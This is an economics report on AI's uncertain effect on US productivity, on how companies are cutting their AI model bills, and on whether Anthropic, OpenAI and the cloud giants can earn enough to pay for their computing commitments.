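Most reports on national productivity are about labour productivity, which is output per hour of work. RAND, a research institute, divides growth in labour productivity into the contributions of better-qualified workers, more equipment per worker, and a remainder called total factor productivity. Economists use this remainder, the growth that extra labour and capital don't explain, as a rough measure of better technology and organization.

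Companies can also work their staff and machines harder for a while. The economics newsletter The Overshoot explains that economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco estimate this effect and remove it because it reflects extra effort rather than greater efficiency.

*Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation* (Li, 2026) uses that bank's data to compare average annual growth in American business now and in two earlier periods.

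| Period | Output per hour | Total factor productivity |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 to 2004 | 3.3% | 2.0% |
| 2005 to 2022 | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| 2023 to mid-2026 | 2.5% | 0.7% |

Output per hour has clearly grown faster since 2023, by about one percentage point a year. But total factor productivity accounts for only 0.2 points of that increase. More equipment and heavier use of it together added 1.3 points a year to growth after the start of 2023, nearly double their earlier contribution. During the internet boom, by contrast, total factor productivity accounted for well over half the growth.

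AI could still have contributed through the equipment bought to run it. If a company buys servers for AI and its staff produce more as a result, economists attribute much of the gain to capital rather than to total factor productivity. The figure for total factor productivity can therefore be low even if AI is useful, but there is no sign in it yet of the broad improvement in efficiency that computers brought in the late 1990s.

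The latest figures look worse. BCA Research, an investment research firm, reported in October 2026 that total factor productivity, adjusted for how fully companies use their capacity, did not grow in the second quarter. In *Is AI Increasing Productivity?*, from December 2025, the firm had already called the evidence for an AI-driven boom "not convincing".

The adjusted measure in the San Francisco Fed's *Total Factor Productivity* series, as of August, fell by about 0.55 per cent in the second quarter, an annual rate of 2.19 per cent. Over the four quarters to the end of June, it fell by 0.42 per cent.

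One quarter is weak evidence, however, and most of this fall comes from the bank's adjustment for how intensively companies used their workers and machines. Before the adjustment, total factor productivity fell at an annual rate of 0.34 per cent. The bank estimated that intensity rose at an annual rate of 1.85 per cent, and subtracted that as well. Nobody can directly observe effort across a whole economy, and a modest error in the estimate would change the result a lot. Total factor productivity is what remains after economists have accounted for everything else, so it also includes any errors in the figures for output, hours and capital.

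The series is also volatile. In the third quarter of 2025 the adjusted measure *grew* at an annual rate of 2.35 per cent. AI did not become much less useful over the next nine months, so a single quarter's figure is not proof that it has succeeded or failed. Luck, in *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, put growth over the year to March 2026 at 0.07 per cent. Three months later the yearly figure was below zero, and future revisions could move it again.

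The weakness over a full year is more informative, especially since labour productivity has slowed too. It rose at an annual rate of 1.4 per cent in the second quarter, after averaging more than 2 per cent in 2024 and 2025, according to Haver Analytics' *Productivity* (2026). But output grew slowly in the same period, so the slowdown may be due more to a weaker economy than to AI.

If AI were behind the faster growth since 2023, the industries that use it most should have sped up most, but Li found that they mostly had not. Census Bureau surveys show the heaviest use in professional services, information, finance and education. Of these, only professional services, which include law and consulting, added more to growth in 2024 and 2025 than before the pandemic. Carollo and colleagues similarly think most of the faster growth has causes that predate generative AI.

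The information sector has the strongest recent productivity numbers. Its output per worker rose 13.7 per cent in the year to the second quarter of 2026, against 2.17 per cent for the whole economy, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026). That was also well above the sector's average of 7.68 per cent a year since 2010. Stephen Brown of the consultancy Capital Economics saw a similar pattern in technology industries in late 2025, when output rose as employment fell, and concluded that AI was making "a large contribution".

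But the information sector includes data centres, which employ few workers relative to their revenue. When a cloud giant opens one and rents it to an AI lab, the sector's output per worker rises, even if the lab's customers get nothing useful from its models. The sector also employs only 1.8 per cent of American workers. Some of its productivity gain probably comes from programmers who use AI, but the gain is weak evidence about productivity at the law firms, banks and manufacturers whose spending has to pay for the data centres.

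Productivity growth since 2022 has been stronger than earlier growth but less widely shared across industries. The Kansas City Fed's *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?* ranks industries from weakest to strongest and adds up their contributions one by one. The running total stays below zero for much of the ranking and then climbs, which means a fairly small group of industries accounted for the overall gain.

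### A delay or an absence of gains?

Today's weak productivity figures may be typical of a successful technology's early years. The economist Robert Solow wrote in 1987 that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and American productivity growth took about another decade to pick up. In 2021, Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson proposed the "productivity J-curve" to explain such delays. *AI is everywhere except in the GDP numbers* (Messer, 2026) applies it to AI.

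To get the full benefit of a major new technology, a company has to retrain staff, redesign procedures and clean up its data. National statistics count a new building as investment but not most of this work, so at first the company seems to produce less with the same resources.

Suppose a law firm with 100 staff produces $20 million of work a year. It then takes ten people off client work for a year to redesign its contract work around AI. Output falls to $18 million, and measured productivity falls by 10 per cent. The next year those ten people return to clients, the new system works, and the firm produces $22 million. Measured productivity rises by 22 per cent, although the firm is only 10 per cent more productive than when it started. Measured productivity growth was too low in the first year and too high in the second. On a graph, the dip and later rise look roughly like a J.

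The 1990s also show how hard it is to recognize a productivity boom while it is happening. The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) used a statistical model to estimate the chance that the economy is in a period of high productivity growth. With data up to the end of 2025, the chance was 57 per cent based on labour productivity and 21 per cent based on total factor productivity. The bank's economists also ran the model on data ending in 1997, when the computer boom was already under way. The result was unclear then too, with labour productivity again giving the higher chance.

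That is a reason for patience, but the same pattern could appear even if no boom follows. Early in 2026, some economists thought companies had moved from investing in AI to benefiting from it, a case Fortune (2026) set out in February. Adjusted total factor productivity fell in each of the next two quarters. This counts only slightly against their view because those quarterly figures are so unreliable.

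Believers in the J-curve can treat any disappointing year as part of the dip, so the idea is useful only if people say in advance what they expect to see. If the gains are merely late, companies that reorganized early should pull ahead of similar companies that waited. According to Messer, a 2025 Census Bureau working paper found a J-curve among early adopters of industrial AI. That makes the idea more credible, but factories may not be a good guide to how offices will use language models.

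If a J-curve explains the weak results, companies should also be reorganizing their work. Buying AI subscriptions and cutting staff doesn't produce a J-curve, and Messer thinks the gains won't show in the data until companies stop cutting costs and start building. He founded an AI company, so he has an interest in telling others to invest more. Still, by his argument, a company that has spent two years redesigning its work has a plausible reason for poor results so far, unlike one that has only bought access to a chatbot.

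Productivity gains from AI could appear in earnings calls before they appear in national statistics. If AI is making companies more productive, executives should be able to report gains they have already made, with figures that investors can check. The industries that use AI most should also start to grow faster, and total factor productivity should rise for several years rather than one quarter. If companies have had capable agents for years and none of this has happened, it will be much less convincing to say that the gains are only delayed.

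Messer expects the productivity gains to take five to eight years to show up in the statistics, compared with about fifteen for computers. Griffin doubts that GPUs will still earn high rents when they are five or six years old. If he is right, many of the chips that companies bought in 2026 could stop earning much before their customers' gains arrive.

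## How are companies cutting their AI bills?

Companies are cutting their AI bills mainly by giving routine work to cheaper models, which often cost a tenth as much as the best ones. Some also cap what employees can spend, and some run open-weight models on their own hardware. A few large companies use these methods extensively, but most American businesses still buy mainly from Anthropic and OpenAI. Both labs have sharply cut the prices of their small models while charging many times more for their best ones. So far, use has grown fast enough to keep Anthropic's sales rising.

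### What a company pays for

Labs charge one price per token for input, the text a model reads, and a higher price for output, the text it writes. A token is about three quarters of an English word, according to Anthropic's *Pricing*. The table gives list prices per million tokens from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 5.5* and Doubleword's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813*. Doubleword runs open-weight models for customers, in this case one from the Chinese lab DeepSeek.

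| Model | Type | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Frontier model | $8.00 | $40.00 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 (prompts up to 100,000 tokens) | Cheap model from the same lab | $0.10 | $0.50 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Open-weight model | $1.32 | $3.96 |

Haiku costs one eightieth as much as Fable. It is much cheaper than DeepSeek V4 Pro, so a company can save a lot without leaving Anthropic. But DeepSeek's model is meant for harder work than Haiku is, such as coding and long agent tasks. Claude Sonnet 5.5, Anthropic's mid-priced model, may be a closer comparison. It costs $2 for input and $10 for output.

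A chat is cheap even on the best model. A 300-token question with a 500-token answer costs about two cents on Fable. An agent costs far more because it works in steps, and at each step the model reads everything so far, including its instructions, the files it has opened and the results of its searches. If each step adds 2,000 tokens, the model reads 2,000 tokens at the first step, 4,000 at the second and 200,000 at the hundredth. Over 100 steps, that adds up to 10.1 million tokens, or about $81 at Fable's input price.

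Labs reduce this cost by caching, which means they store text the model has already processed and charge less to reread it. On Fable, rereading costs $0.20 per million tokens instead of $8. The 100 steps then cost about $4, which includes a surcharge for storing new text but excludes the charge for the model's output. Long jobs can still get expensive. In Anthropic's tests, Fable worked on engineering problems for days and sometimes coordinated a thousand or more subagents, helpers that each use their own tokens.

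Employees with subscriptions don't see these calculations. Their company pays a regular fee, and more expensive plans have higher usage limits, according to *Workplaces look for cheaper AI as ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades as a corporate fad* (O'Brien, 2026).

The cost of a job also depends on how many tokens a model uses, and models use different numbers of tokens for the same work. In *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5*, Willison (2026) asked Haiku to draw a pelican riding a bicycle. The drawing cost about 0.09 cents at the lowest effort setting and 3.4 cents at the highest, a 36-fold difference.

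OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at a launch in September that "Pricing tokens doesn't make any sense" and that buyers should look at the price of a completed task. The argument suited OpenAI, which was launching a model at 2.5 times its predecessor's promotional price, according to CloudZero. But it has some merit, and some customers already measure costs this way. Uber found that a code review cost at most $0.30 with an open-weight model and between $0.50 and $2.50 with a frontier model, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*.

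### From usage contests to cutbacks

In the spring of 2026, some technology companies were urging employees to use as many tokens as they could, a fad called "tokenmaxxing". Meta held an internal competition that rewarded it. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which makes money when people use more tokens, said something was wrong if an engineer paid $500,000 wasn't using $250,000 worth of them. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Uber had spent its entire AI budget for 2026 in four months, and that another company had reportedly spent half a billion dollars in one month after failing to limit employees' use.

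Companies had therefore encouraged some of the wasteful spending that they later cut. The cuts are little evidence about whether AI is useful, but they do suggest that part of the labs' growth in the spring came from demand that could not last.

The dating app Tinder's AI costs rose just as suddenly. In January 2026, it was spending at a rate of about $1 million a year. By July, that rate was $10 million. Its chief technology officer, Vinay Kuruvila, told the Financial Times that he didn't want another tenfold rise, according to a Chinese account of the newspaper's article, 机器之心's *OpenAI们被嫌死贵，美国大厂转向开源模型，中国成最大赢家* (2026). Tinder has started sending some requests from ordinary users to open-weight models. Kuruvila thinks today's frontier models are good enough for about 90 per cent of Tinder's tasks, so he would have little reason to pay extra once open-weight models catch up.

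The American telecoms company AT&T has moved much more of its work to open-weight models. It told the Financial Times that they handle about 40 per cent of its AI work and that it wants to reach 70 per cent within a year. AT&T processes about 45 billion tokens a day, so its choice of models greatly affects its bill. If all of those were input tokens, it would pay about $131 million a year at Fable's full list price and $1.6 million at Haiku's. Its real bill is surely between the two, since it uses many models and can cache text.

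The reports agree that AT&T is shifting towards open models, but they give different percentages. *Corporate America is getting hooked on open-source AI* (Tan, 2026) puts the share at 20 per cent in May and 40 per cent later. Dow Jones' *Why AT&T is Betting Big on Open-Weight AI* puts it at about 25 per cent of overall use in August, with 70 to 80 per cent expected "over time". PYMNTS's *AT&T Slashes AI Costs by Adopting Model Routers and Open Source* gives 40 per cent of employees' queries, with a goal of 60 to 70 per cent in the coming years. The company is probably measuring different things, and the one-year deadline is the most ambitious version of its plan.

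AT&T mostly uses American open-weight models, including Nvidia's Nemotron and Google's Gemma. PYMNTS reports that it was not using models from the Chinese labs DeepSeek and Moonshot but was assessing the risks. AT&T has also further trained a version of Gemma on telecoms material because its staff found most large models didn't know enough about the industry, according to Fierce Network's *Open models are driving AT&T’s AI ‘tokenomics’ strategy*.

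Some companies make or lose money depending on what they pay for AI models. Harvey sells AI tools to law firms. According to *AI model costs are pushing startups towards cheaper open weights* (Constantin, 2026), its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing its service, fell from about 50 per cent to minus 50 per cent by June. Harvey was then spending $150 on direct costs for every $100 of revenue. The margin turned positive again after the company built its own model on Kimi K3, an open-weight model from Moonshot.

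### Routing, caps and running models in-house

Routing means sending each task to the cheapest model that does it well enough. A router might send customer email sorting to Haiku and a difficult software bug to Fable. The router can be a set of rules or a small model that judges how hard each request is. According to Patience (2026) in *Patience on AI*, Google and Microsoft now sell or release routing tools. Google's agent chooses between the company's Gemini models and Anthropic's Claude.

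The main drawback of routing is mistakes by the cheaper model. Suppose a task costs $1 on a frontier model and 10 cents on a cheap one, and the cheap model fails one time in five. If software can detect each failure and send the task to the frontier model, the average cost is 30 cents, still a large saving. But if an employee on $60 an hour has to spend two minutes checking each answer, the checking costs $2, and the frontier model would have been cheaper overall, provided its answers needed less checking. Routing therefore works best for tasks whose results software can check.

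Spending caps are simpler. A company sets a limit for each employee or team, and when they reach it, their work stops or moves to a cheaper model. A cap would have prevented the half-billion-dollar month. But it restricts valuable work as well as waste, and an employee who has found an unusually good use for AI is likely to hit the limit first. Caps also don't make individual tasks cheaper.

Running models in-house replaces the charge per token with the cost of hardware, electricity and staff, which a company must pay even when nobody is using the model. If a company could run DeepSeek V4 Pro for a total of $500,000 a year, and Doubleword would charge about $2 per million tokens for a mix of three parts input to one part output, the company would break even at about 250 billion tokens a year, or nearly 700 million a day, provided its hardware could handle that many. AT&T uses far more than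 that, but a law firm that summarizes a few hundred contracts a day would not reach that volume.

Companies can also use open-weight models to keep data private. Digital Realty, which runs data centres, has built an internal chat system on them so that customer data never reaches an outside lab. Snehal Antani, who runs the security company Horizon3.ai, warned in July in Fortune (2026) that startups using cheap Chinese models risk exposing code and user data to foreign surveillance. Running the model on private hardware should remove much of that risk, though not the danger of flaws in the model itself.

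### How common is this?

AT&T and Tinder are ahead of most companies. Fortune (2026) reported in August that 6.1 per cent of businesses that pay for AI were paying a platform that serves open-weight and Chinese models in July, up from 4.5 per cent in January. The figures come from Ramp, which provides company cards and tracks its customers' spending. The true share is probably higher, because the figures probably leave out companies that run such models themselves. Still, *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches* (Kulp, 2026), published that month, called open-weight models "far from the norm" in large companies. Scott Likens of the consultancy PwC told Kulp that clients talked about them constantly but that he didn't see them in use at scale.

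The shift to open-weight models looks far more dramatic on Vercel's AI Gateway, a service that developers use to reach many models. Their share of tokens there rose from 7 per cent in December 2025 to 56 per cent in August 2026. But gateway users are unusual customers, because they have already made it easy to switch models. Open-weight models' share of spending may also be much smaller than their share of tokens. If they cost a tenth as much per token as other models, 56 per cent of tokens would account for only about 11 per cent of spending.

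Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) helps explain how both kinds of figures can be right. In its survey of developers, 79 per cent used open models and 71 per cent used closed ones, with half using both. But open models reached production (everyday use in a finished product) 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. Developers' most common complaints were hardware costs, security, maintenance and difficult deployment. Mozilla campaigns for open technology, which makes its findings about open models' drawbacks more believable.

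Open-weight models are also somewhat less capable. AT&T has generally found them six to ten months behind frontier models, while Mozilla estimates the lag at about four months. The difference hardly matters for sorting emails, but it can affect whether an agent that must work unsupervised for a day finishes the job.

Using several models, as opposed to switching to open-weight ones, is already normal. Organizations use seven AI models on average, according to a report by the software company F5 cited in International Business Times' *The AI World Keeps Shifting* (2026). So Griffin was right that the shrewdest companies sort their tasks by price, and the practice has spread well beyond them. But companies that switch to cheaper models often keep paying the same labs, because Anthropic and OpenAI sell cheap models too.

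### Do cheaper tokens shrink the labs' sales?

Suppose a company pays a lab $10 million a year and moves 70 per cent of its work to models that cost a tenth as much. The remaining work costs $3 million and the moved work costs $0.7 million, so the bill falls to $3.7 million. The company's total use must then grow to about 2.7 times its current level before it pays $10 million again.

That assumes all its work grows equally. If only the cheap work grows, it has to increase tenfold, while the expensive work alone would have to grow to a little over three times its size. If the cheap model is an open-weight model that someone else runs, the lab keeps only the $3 million and needs its remaining business to grow to 3.3 times its size.

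Patience expects cheap models to limit the labs' prices because open-weight models "don't need to win market share to set the price". Customers can get a discount by threatening to switch. On this view, Ramp's 6.1 per cent understates how much open-weight models hurt the labs. Mills (2026), in *Cheap, powerful models are the new AI frontier*, is more optimistic for the industry, reporting that the price war may hurt profit margins but is increasing demand. For example, a law firm that would never pay two dollars a contract to have AI read its whole archive might pay two cents.

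Prices for small models have fallen, as Patience would predict. On 30 July, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, its cheapest model, by about 80 per cent, to $0.20 for input and $1.20 for output, according to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026). Luna's successor came out in September at $0.10 and $0.50. On 7 October, Anthropic launched Haiku 5.5 at the same price, down from $1 and $5 for the previous Haiku.

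Willison found that the new Haiku splits the same text into about 1.25 times as many tokens as the old one, which reduces the advertised 90 per cent saving to 87.5 per cent on that text. Prompts above 100,000 tokens cost five times as much per token as shorter ones, or half the old price. Kanchwala, in *Anthropic Launches Claude Haiku 5.5*, puts the overall fall in cost at around 75 per cent. At that rate, customers would have to use Haiku four times as much for Anthropic to earn the same from it.

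Anthropic matched OpenAI's price to the cent, which suggests that the two labs' rivalry contributed to the price cuts at least as much as open-weight models did. Models also get cheaper to run, so a price cut doesn't always mean a thinner margin.

Price cuts are smaller for the most powerful models. In July OpenAI left the price of GPT-5.6 Sol, then its most powerful model, unchanged. In September it launched GPT-6 Astra at $10 for input and $50 for output. Anthropic charged the same for Fable 5.1 and took 20 per cent off for Fable 5.2. The labs can evidently still charge a lot for work that cheap models can't do, but that work may be a modest part of their business. Fable 5, then Anthropic's most expensive model, accounted for only 11 per cent of what businesses spent on the company's models in August, according to Ramp data cited by International Business Times, though it had been on sale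 for only about two months.

Usage figures are some evidence for Mills's view. Anthropic's revenue grew about 45 per cent in the third quarter, according to Patience, even though OpenAI had cut its prices in July and many customers were economising. That growth was much slower than the previous quarter's 147 per cent, and it came before the Haiku cut. New customers may also account for much of the growth, in which case it doesn't show that existing customers spend more when prices fall.

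Evidence from individual customers is less encouraging for the labs. The crypto exchange Coinbase says routing has in some cases kept its costs roughly flat while its token use grows exponentially, according to Tunguz's *Three forces are reshaping the AI cost structure*. AT&T intends to stop its staff's spending on the two labs' models from growing, The Information reports in *AT&T is Using Open Source Models to Curb Anthropic Bills*. If the labs' share of AT&T's AI work falls from 60 to 30 per cent and prices stay constant, AT&T can double its use of AI without paying the labs more.

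The price of open-weight models can rise too. On 16 August, DeepSeek raised its output prices to between 2.3 and 4.6 times their previous level, which Mozilla calls the first increase in an open model's list price. Other companies can run the same model and undercut DeepSeek, but they need chips. Open-weight models therefore limit how much the labs can charge, but that limit depends partly on how much computing power is available.

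## Can AI companies earn enough to pay for the computing power they have ordered?

Anthropic can probably pay its computing bills for the next year, because its revenue is growing fast and it has more than $200 billion in cash and credit. Its bills then rise steeply, and it will need roughly two and a half to four times its present revenue to pay them. Its revenue has been growing much faster than that requires, but the growth has to last for years, and most customers can cut their spending at any time. The known figures for OpenAI look weaker. The big cloud companies are far richer than either lab, but two of them are already spending more cash than their businesses bring in.

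Dani Burger asked Griffin about this problem in October, when Anthropic was reportedly planning to spend another $750 billion on computing while its customers were cutting their bills. According to 龙, Griffin answered that it depended on whether Anthropic could make its models a necessity, as a model that helped defeat cancer would be for drug companies.

Customers keep buying a necessity even when their budgets shrink or a rival product is cheaper. Few of the tasks that companies now give AI models make a particular model a necessity. A law firm, for example, can use a cheaper model or a junior lawyer to summarize its contracts. Griffin mentioned only the drug industry, but Anthropic would probably have to become a necessity in many industries to pay its bills.

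### What Anthropic's accounts show

American law required Anthropic to publish its accounts because it was about to sell shares to the public. Its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), came out on 26 October, less than a week after Griffin's interview. An amended version on 2 November added third-quarter results. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) gives the main figures.

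| | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Growth on the previous quarter | about 144% | about 47% |
| Operating expenses | $10.6 billion | $17.5 billion |
| Operating result | $974 million profit | $567 million loss |
| Adjusted operating margin | 19% | 15% |

Anthropic's revenue was about 12 times what it had been a year earlier. Percentage growth usually slows as a company gets bigger, but Anthropic's growth also slowed in dollars, from about $6.8 billion of added quarterly revenue in the second quarter to $5.4 billion in the third. Part of the difference came from lower prices and discounts, which Anthropic estimates cost it about $600 million. That figure doesn't include the large price cut on its Haiku model a week after the quarter ended.

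A company makes an operating loss when the costs of running the business, before interest and tax, exceed its revenue. Anthropic mostly blames its operating loss on computing power bought on short contracts, which costs much more than capacity booked years ahead. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, puts spending on these short contracts at $5 billion, more than a quarter of all operating expenses. If long contracts had supplied the same capacity for a third less, Anthropic would have saved about $1.7 billion and made an operating profit.

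But the operating loss also includes $2 billion of non-cash charges for a programme that matches employees' donations to charity. Without them, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion, even with the expensive computing.

The adjusted margin leaves out the donation charges and the cost of the shares that Anthropic gives its staff as pay. By this measure, Anthropic kept 15 cents of every dollar of revenue. Adjusted figures make a company look more profitable than it is, because staff who got no shares would want more cash. But the adjusted margin is a better guide than the operating loss to whether Anthropic could pay its bills that autumn.

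The $23.3 billion net loss has little to do with selling AI. About $21.9 billion of it came from changes in the value of convertible notes and similar agreements, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). A convertible note is a loan that the lender can exchange for shares. Suppose an investor lends a company $10 billion, and the shares it could claim in return rise in value to $30 billion. The company then records a $20 billion loss, even though its shares are worth more and no cash has left it. Existing shareholders do lose out, since they will own a smaller part of the company.

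The same kind of charge made up $94 billion of the $104 billion that Anthropic lost in the first nine months of the year, according to AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). Much of the remaining loss of about $10 billion was probably not cash either, because Anthropic had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026).

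### What Anthropic has promised to pay

By November, Anthropic had committed to spending $895.4 billion, nearly all of it on computing power and infrastructure. Burger's $750 billion was an earlier figure for much the same commitments. The Wall Street Journal took it from Anthropic's S-1 before the filing was public. When Anthropic published the filing on 26 October, Mowshowitz put the commitments at roughly $800 billion, almost $100 billion less than the total a week later.

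The November figure includes contracts that Anthropic signed after 30 September and leases that have not started. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reported a much lower figure from the October version. Anthropic was therefore probably still signing large contracts while it prepared to sell shares, though the two counts may also differ in what they include. The $895.4 billion leaves out computing contracts without a fixed price, which Anthropic expects to cost another $150 billion to $175 billion, bringing the total to more than $1 trillion.

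The payments stretch over 19 years, and the largest come in the late 2020s. The table uses the dates that EconoTimes reports and is based on the assumption that the total to 2030 includes the first year's payments. Each yearly average is a period's total divided by the number of years in it.

| Period | Payments due | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $69.8 billion | $70 billion |
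| October 2027 to December 2030 | $377.7 billion | $116 billion |
| 2031 to 2045 | $447.9 billion | $30 billion |

About $213.8 billion of this may never fall due, because it belongs to contracts that can be cancelled or that will start only under certain conditions. A right to cancel can greatly reduce what a company has to pay. Anthropic pays SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and AI company, $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 to use its data centres, and either company can leave with 90 days' notice, according to Inter Capital, an investment site that cites SpaceX's filing. The deal could cost up to $45 billion, but Anthropic could get out of it for less than $4 billion. SpaceX could also leave, perhaps when computing power is scarce and another customer offers more.

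That leaves about $680 billion that is harder to escape. Some of the long contracts are "take-or-pay", which means Anthropic has to pay for the capacity even if it doesn't use it.

Anthropic's customers have made far weaker promises. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that they can leave at any time. In the first nine months of 2026, 79 per cent of revenue came from services that customers pay for as they use them, so a company that halves its use roughly halves its bill. Around a fifth of first-half revenue came from two customers, according to Patience, who wants that explained before anyone values Anthropic at $1.5 trillion. If both switched to a rival and Anthropic's costs didn't fall, it would lose more revenue than its adjusted margin could absorb.

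### How much revenue would be enough?

Anthropic's commitments are about 13 times its annualised revenue of $67.8 billion (third-quarter revenue multiplied by four). The period to the end of 2030 is a better test, because that ratio compares 19 years of bills with one year of income. If revenue stayed at its current level, Anthropic would take in about $288 billion by then and owe $447.5 billion, so its revenue has to grow.

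How much Anthropic has to grow depends on the share of revenue it can spend on these contracts. The rest must cover staff, any other computing power, tax and profit. The table shows the yearly revenue that would cover an average bill of $116 billion, and the steady growth Anthropic would need to reach that revenue by May 2029, the middle of the most expensive period.

| Share of revenue spent on the contracts | Revenue needed per year | Multiple of present revenue | Growth needed per quarter |
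|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | $290 billion | 4.3 | 14% |
| 50% | $232 billion | 3.4 | 12% |
| 70% | $166 billion | 2.4 | 8.5% |

Anthropic grew by 47 per cent in its latest quarter, so even the first row requires less than a third of that pace. But the company would have to sustain the required rate for almost three years. The middle row's $232 billion is equivalent to $2,320 a year from each of 100 million office workers. Drug companies alone are very unlikely to provide that much.

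Whether Anthropic can pay therefore depends heavily on how quickly its revenue growth slows. If the growth rate halved every quarter, from 47 per cent to about 24, then 12, then 6, yearly revenue would level off at about $105 billion, less than the contracts alone would cost. If the rate instead fell by a quarter each time, to about 35 per cent, then 26, then 20, revenue would level off at about $245 billion, and Anthropic could probably pay. Between the second and third quarters the rate fell by two thirds, faster than in either scenario, but one quarter is not enough to establish a trend.

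These calculations are rough. Anthropic could lower its costs by canceling some contracts, and it might rent out spare capacity if there were demand. But it would also have to pay for computing that the $895.4 billion doesn't include.

### What the share sale changed

Anthropic also has money from investors. On 18 November it priced 980 million shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). The price was above the expected range and valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to AP's *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). The sale raised $81.3 billion, the most any company had raised by going public. The previous record was the $75 billion SpaceX raised in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

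Existing shareholders sold a small part of the 980 million shares, so Anthropic received about $79.4 billion before fees. It already had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit on 30 September. The total of $226 billion is more than three times the payments due in the following 12 months and about half of those due by the end of 2030, though Anthropic would have to repay anything it borrowed.

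The shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November. On 3 December they reached a record of $123.18 and were trading at about $120, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026). The German report *Anthropic-Aktie* (2026) describes a 46 per cent rise in five days to $121, which implies that they had fallen back to near the $83 offer price in between.

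Anthropic gets no cash when other people trade its shares, but a high share price makes it easier to raise money by selling new ones. At $120 a share, the company is worth about $2.2 trillion and could in theory raise another $100 billion by increasing the number of shares by less than 5 per cent. Investors could therefore pay for a lot of computing power that revenue from customers doesn't cover. But they would probably become less willing to buy new shares at the same time as customers cut their spending, which is when Anthropic would most need the money.

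### OpenAI and the cloud giants

OpenAI has not published accounts like Anthropic's, since it is still private. *Anthropic’s S-1, more on “Mo’ Money & Mo’ Problems”* (Parekh, 2026) says OpenAI's share sale is now likely in 2027. In October the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was closer to $50 billion than to the $70 billion in earlier reports, and shares in chipmakers and data-centre companies fell. Patience warns that such figures are one month's revenue multiplied by 12, and that the labs count revenue differently. Even so, OpenAI is probably earning less than Anthropic.

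OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion in 2025, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, which relies on audited accounts that the journalist Ed Zitron obtained and the Financial Times verified. OpenAI spent $2.60 for every dollar of revenue that year. Anthropic spent $1.03 in the third quarter of 2026, but the comparison is unfair because OpenAI's revenue has since grown to nearly four times its 2025 level. OpenAI's costs have surely grown too, and without newer accounts outsiders can't tell whether the gap has narrowed.

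The cloud giants can carry more risk because most of them have large, profitable businesses outside AI, such as Google's advertising and Amazon's online shop. They are also spending far more. In 2026 Amazon plans about $220 billion of capital spending, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, Fortune reported in October. The total is up to $740 billion. The four companies spent about $410 billion in 2025, according to *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026).

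By late October these four and Oracle had committed to more than $3 trillion of future spending, according to a Bloomberg count reported in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (The Next Web, 2026). The total covers data centres, equipment, energy and leases of up to 30 years, as well as some items unrelated to AI. Anthropic's $895.4 billion should not be added to it, because the same project can appear in both figures. If Anthropic agrees to rent a data centre from Amazon, and Amazon orders the equipment to fill it, both companies record a commitment.

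The Next Web also reported that the building boom has pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow. Free cash flow is the cash a company's operations bring in minus its capital spending. If operations bring in $150 billion and the company spends $160 billion on data centres, its free cash flow is minus $10 billion. The company can still report a large profit, because its accounts spread the cost of the data centres over their useful life. Each year's share of that cost will reduce later profits, whether or not the data centres are busy.

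A company with negative free cash flow has to use its savings, borrow or sell shares. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) reported that Google had announced plans to raise $80 billion for its AI build-out. Alphabet and Meta could return to positive cash flow by building less, though the contracts they have already signed limit how quickly they can cut back. Meta has fewer ways to earn its money back because it has no cloud business through which to sell its models or spare computing power.

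### Who loses if a lab cannot pay?

If a lab's revenue levelled off and it could no longer afford the computing power it had ordered, its shareholders would lose first, because the lab would have to sell new shares cheaply, accept a rescue or go bankrupt. It would also ask its suppliers for easier terms. They might well agree, since partial payment can be better for them than an empty data centre.

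If the lab stopped paying altogether, the data centre's owner would be left with the building, the chips and any debt it had taken on to buy them. It would need to find a new tenant at the market rent at the time. The chipmaker would keep the money for chips it had already delivered but would lose future orders.

Amazon or Alphabet could survive such a loss. Smaller companies that rent out AI chips might not, because they depend on borrowed money and a few large tenants. Microsoft and Anthropic account for about 85 per cent of the British company Nscale's contracted business, according to Patience. In October Nscale lost Microsoft as the main tenant of a planned data centre near London, shortly before it hoped to sell shares. If a company like that failed, its lenders would take over its chips, possibly while other failing companies were selling theirs.

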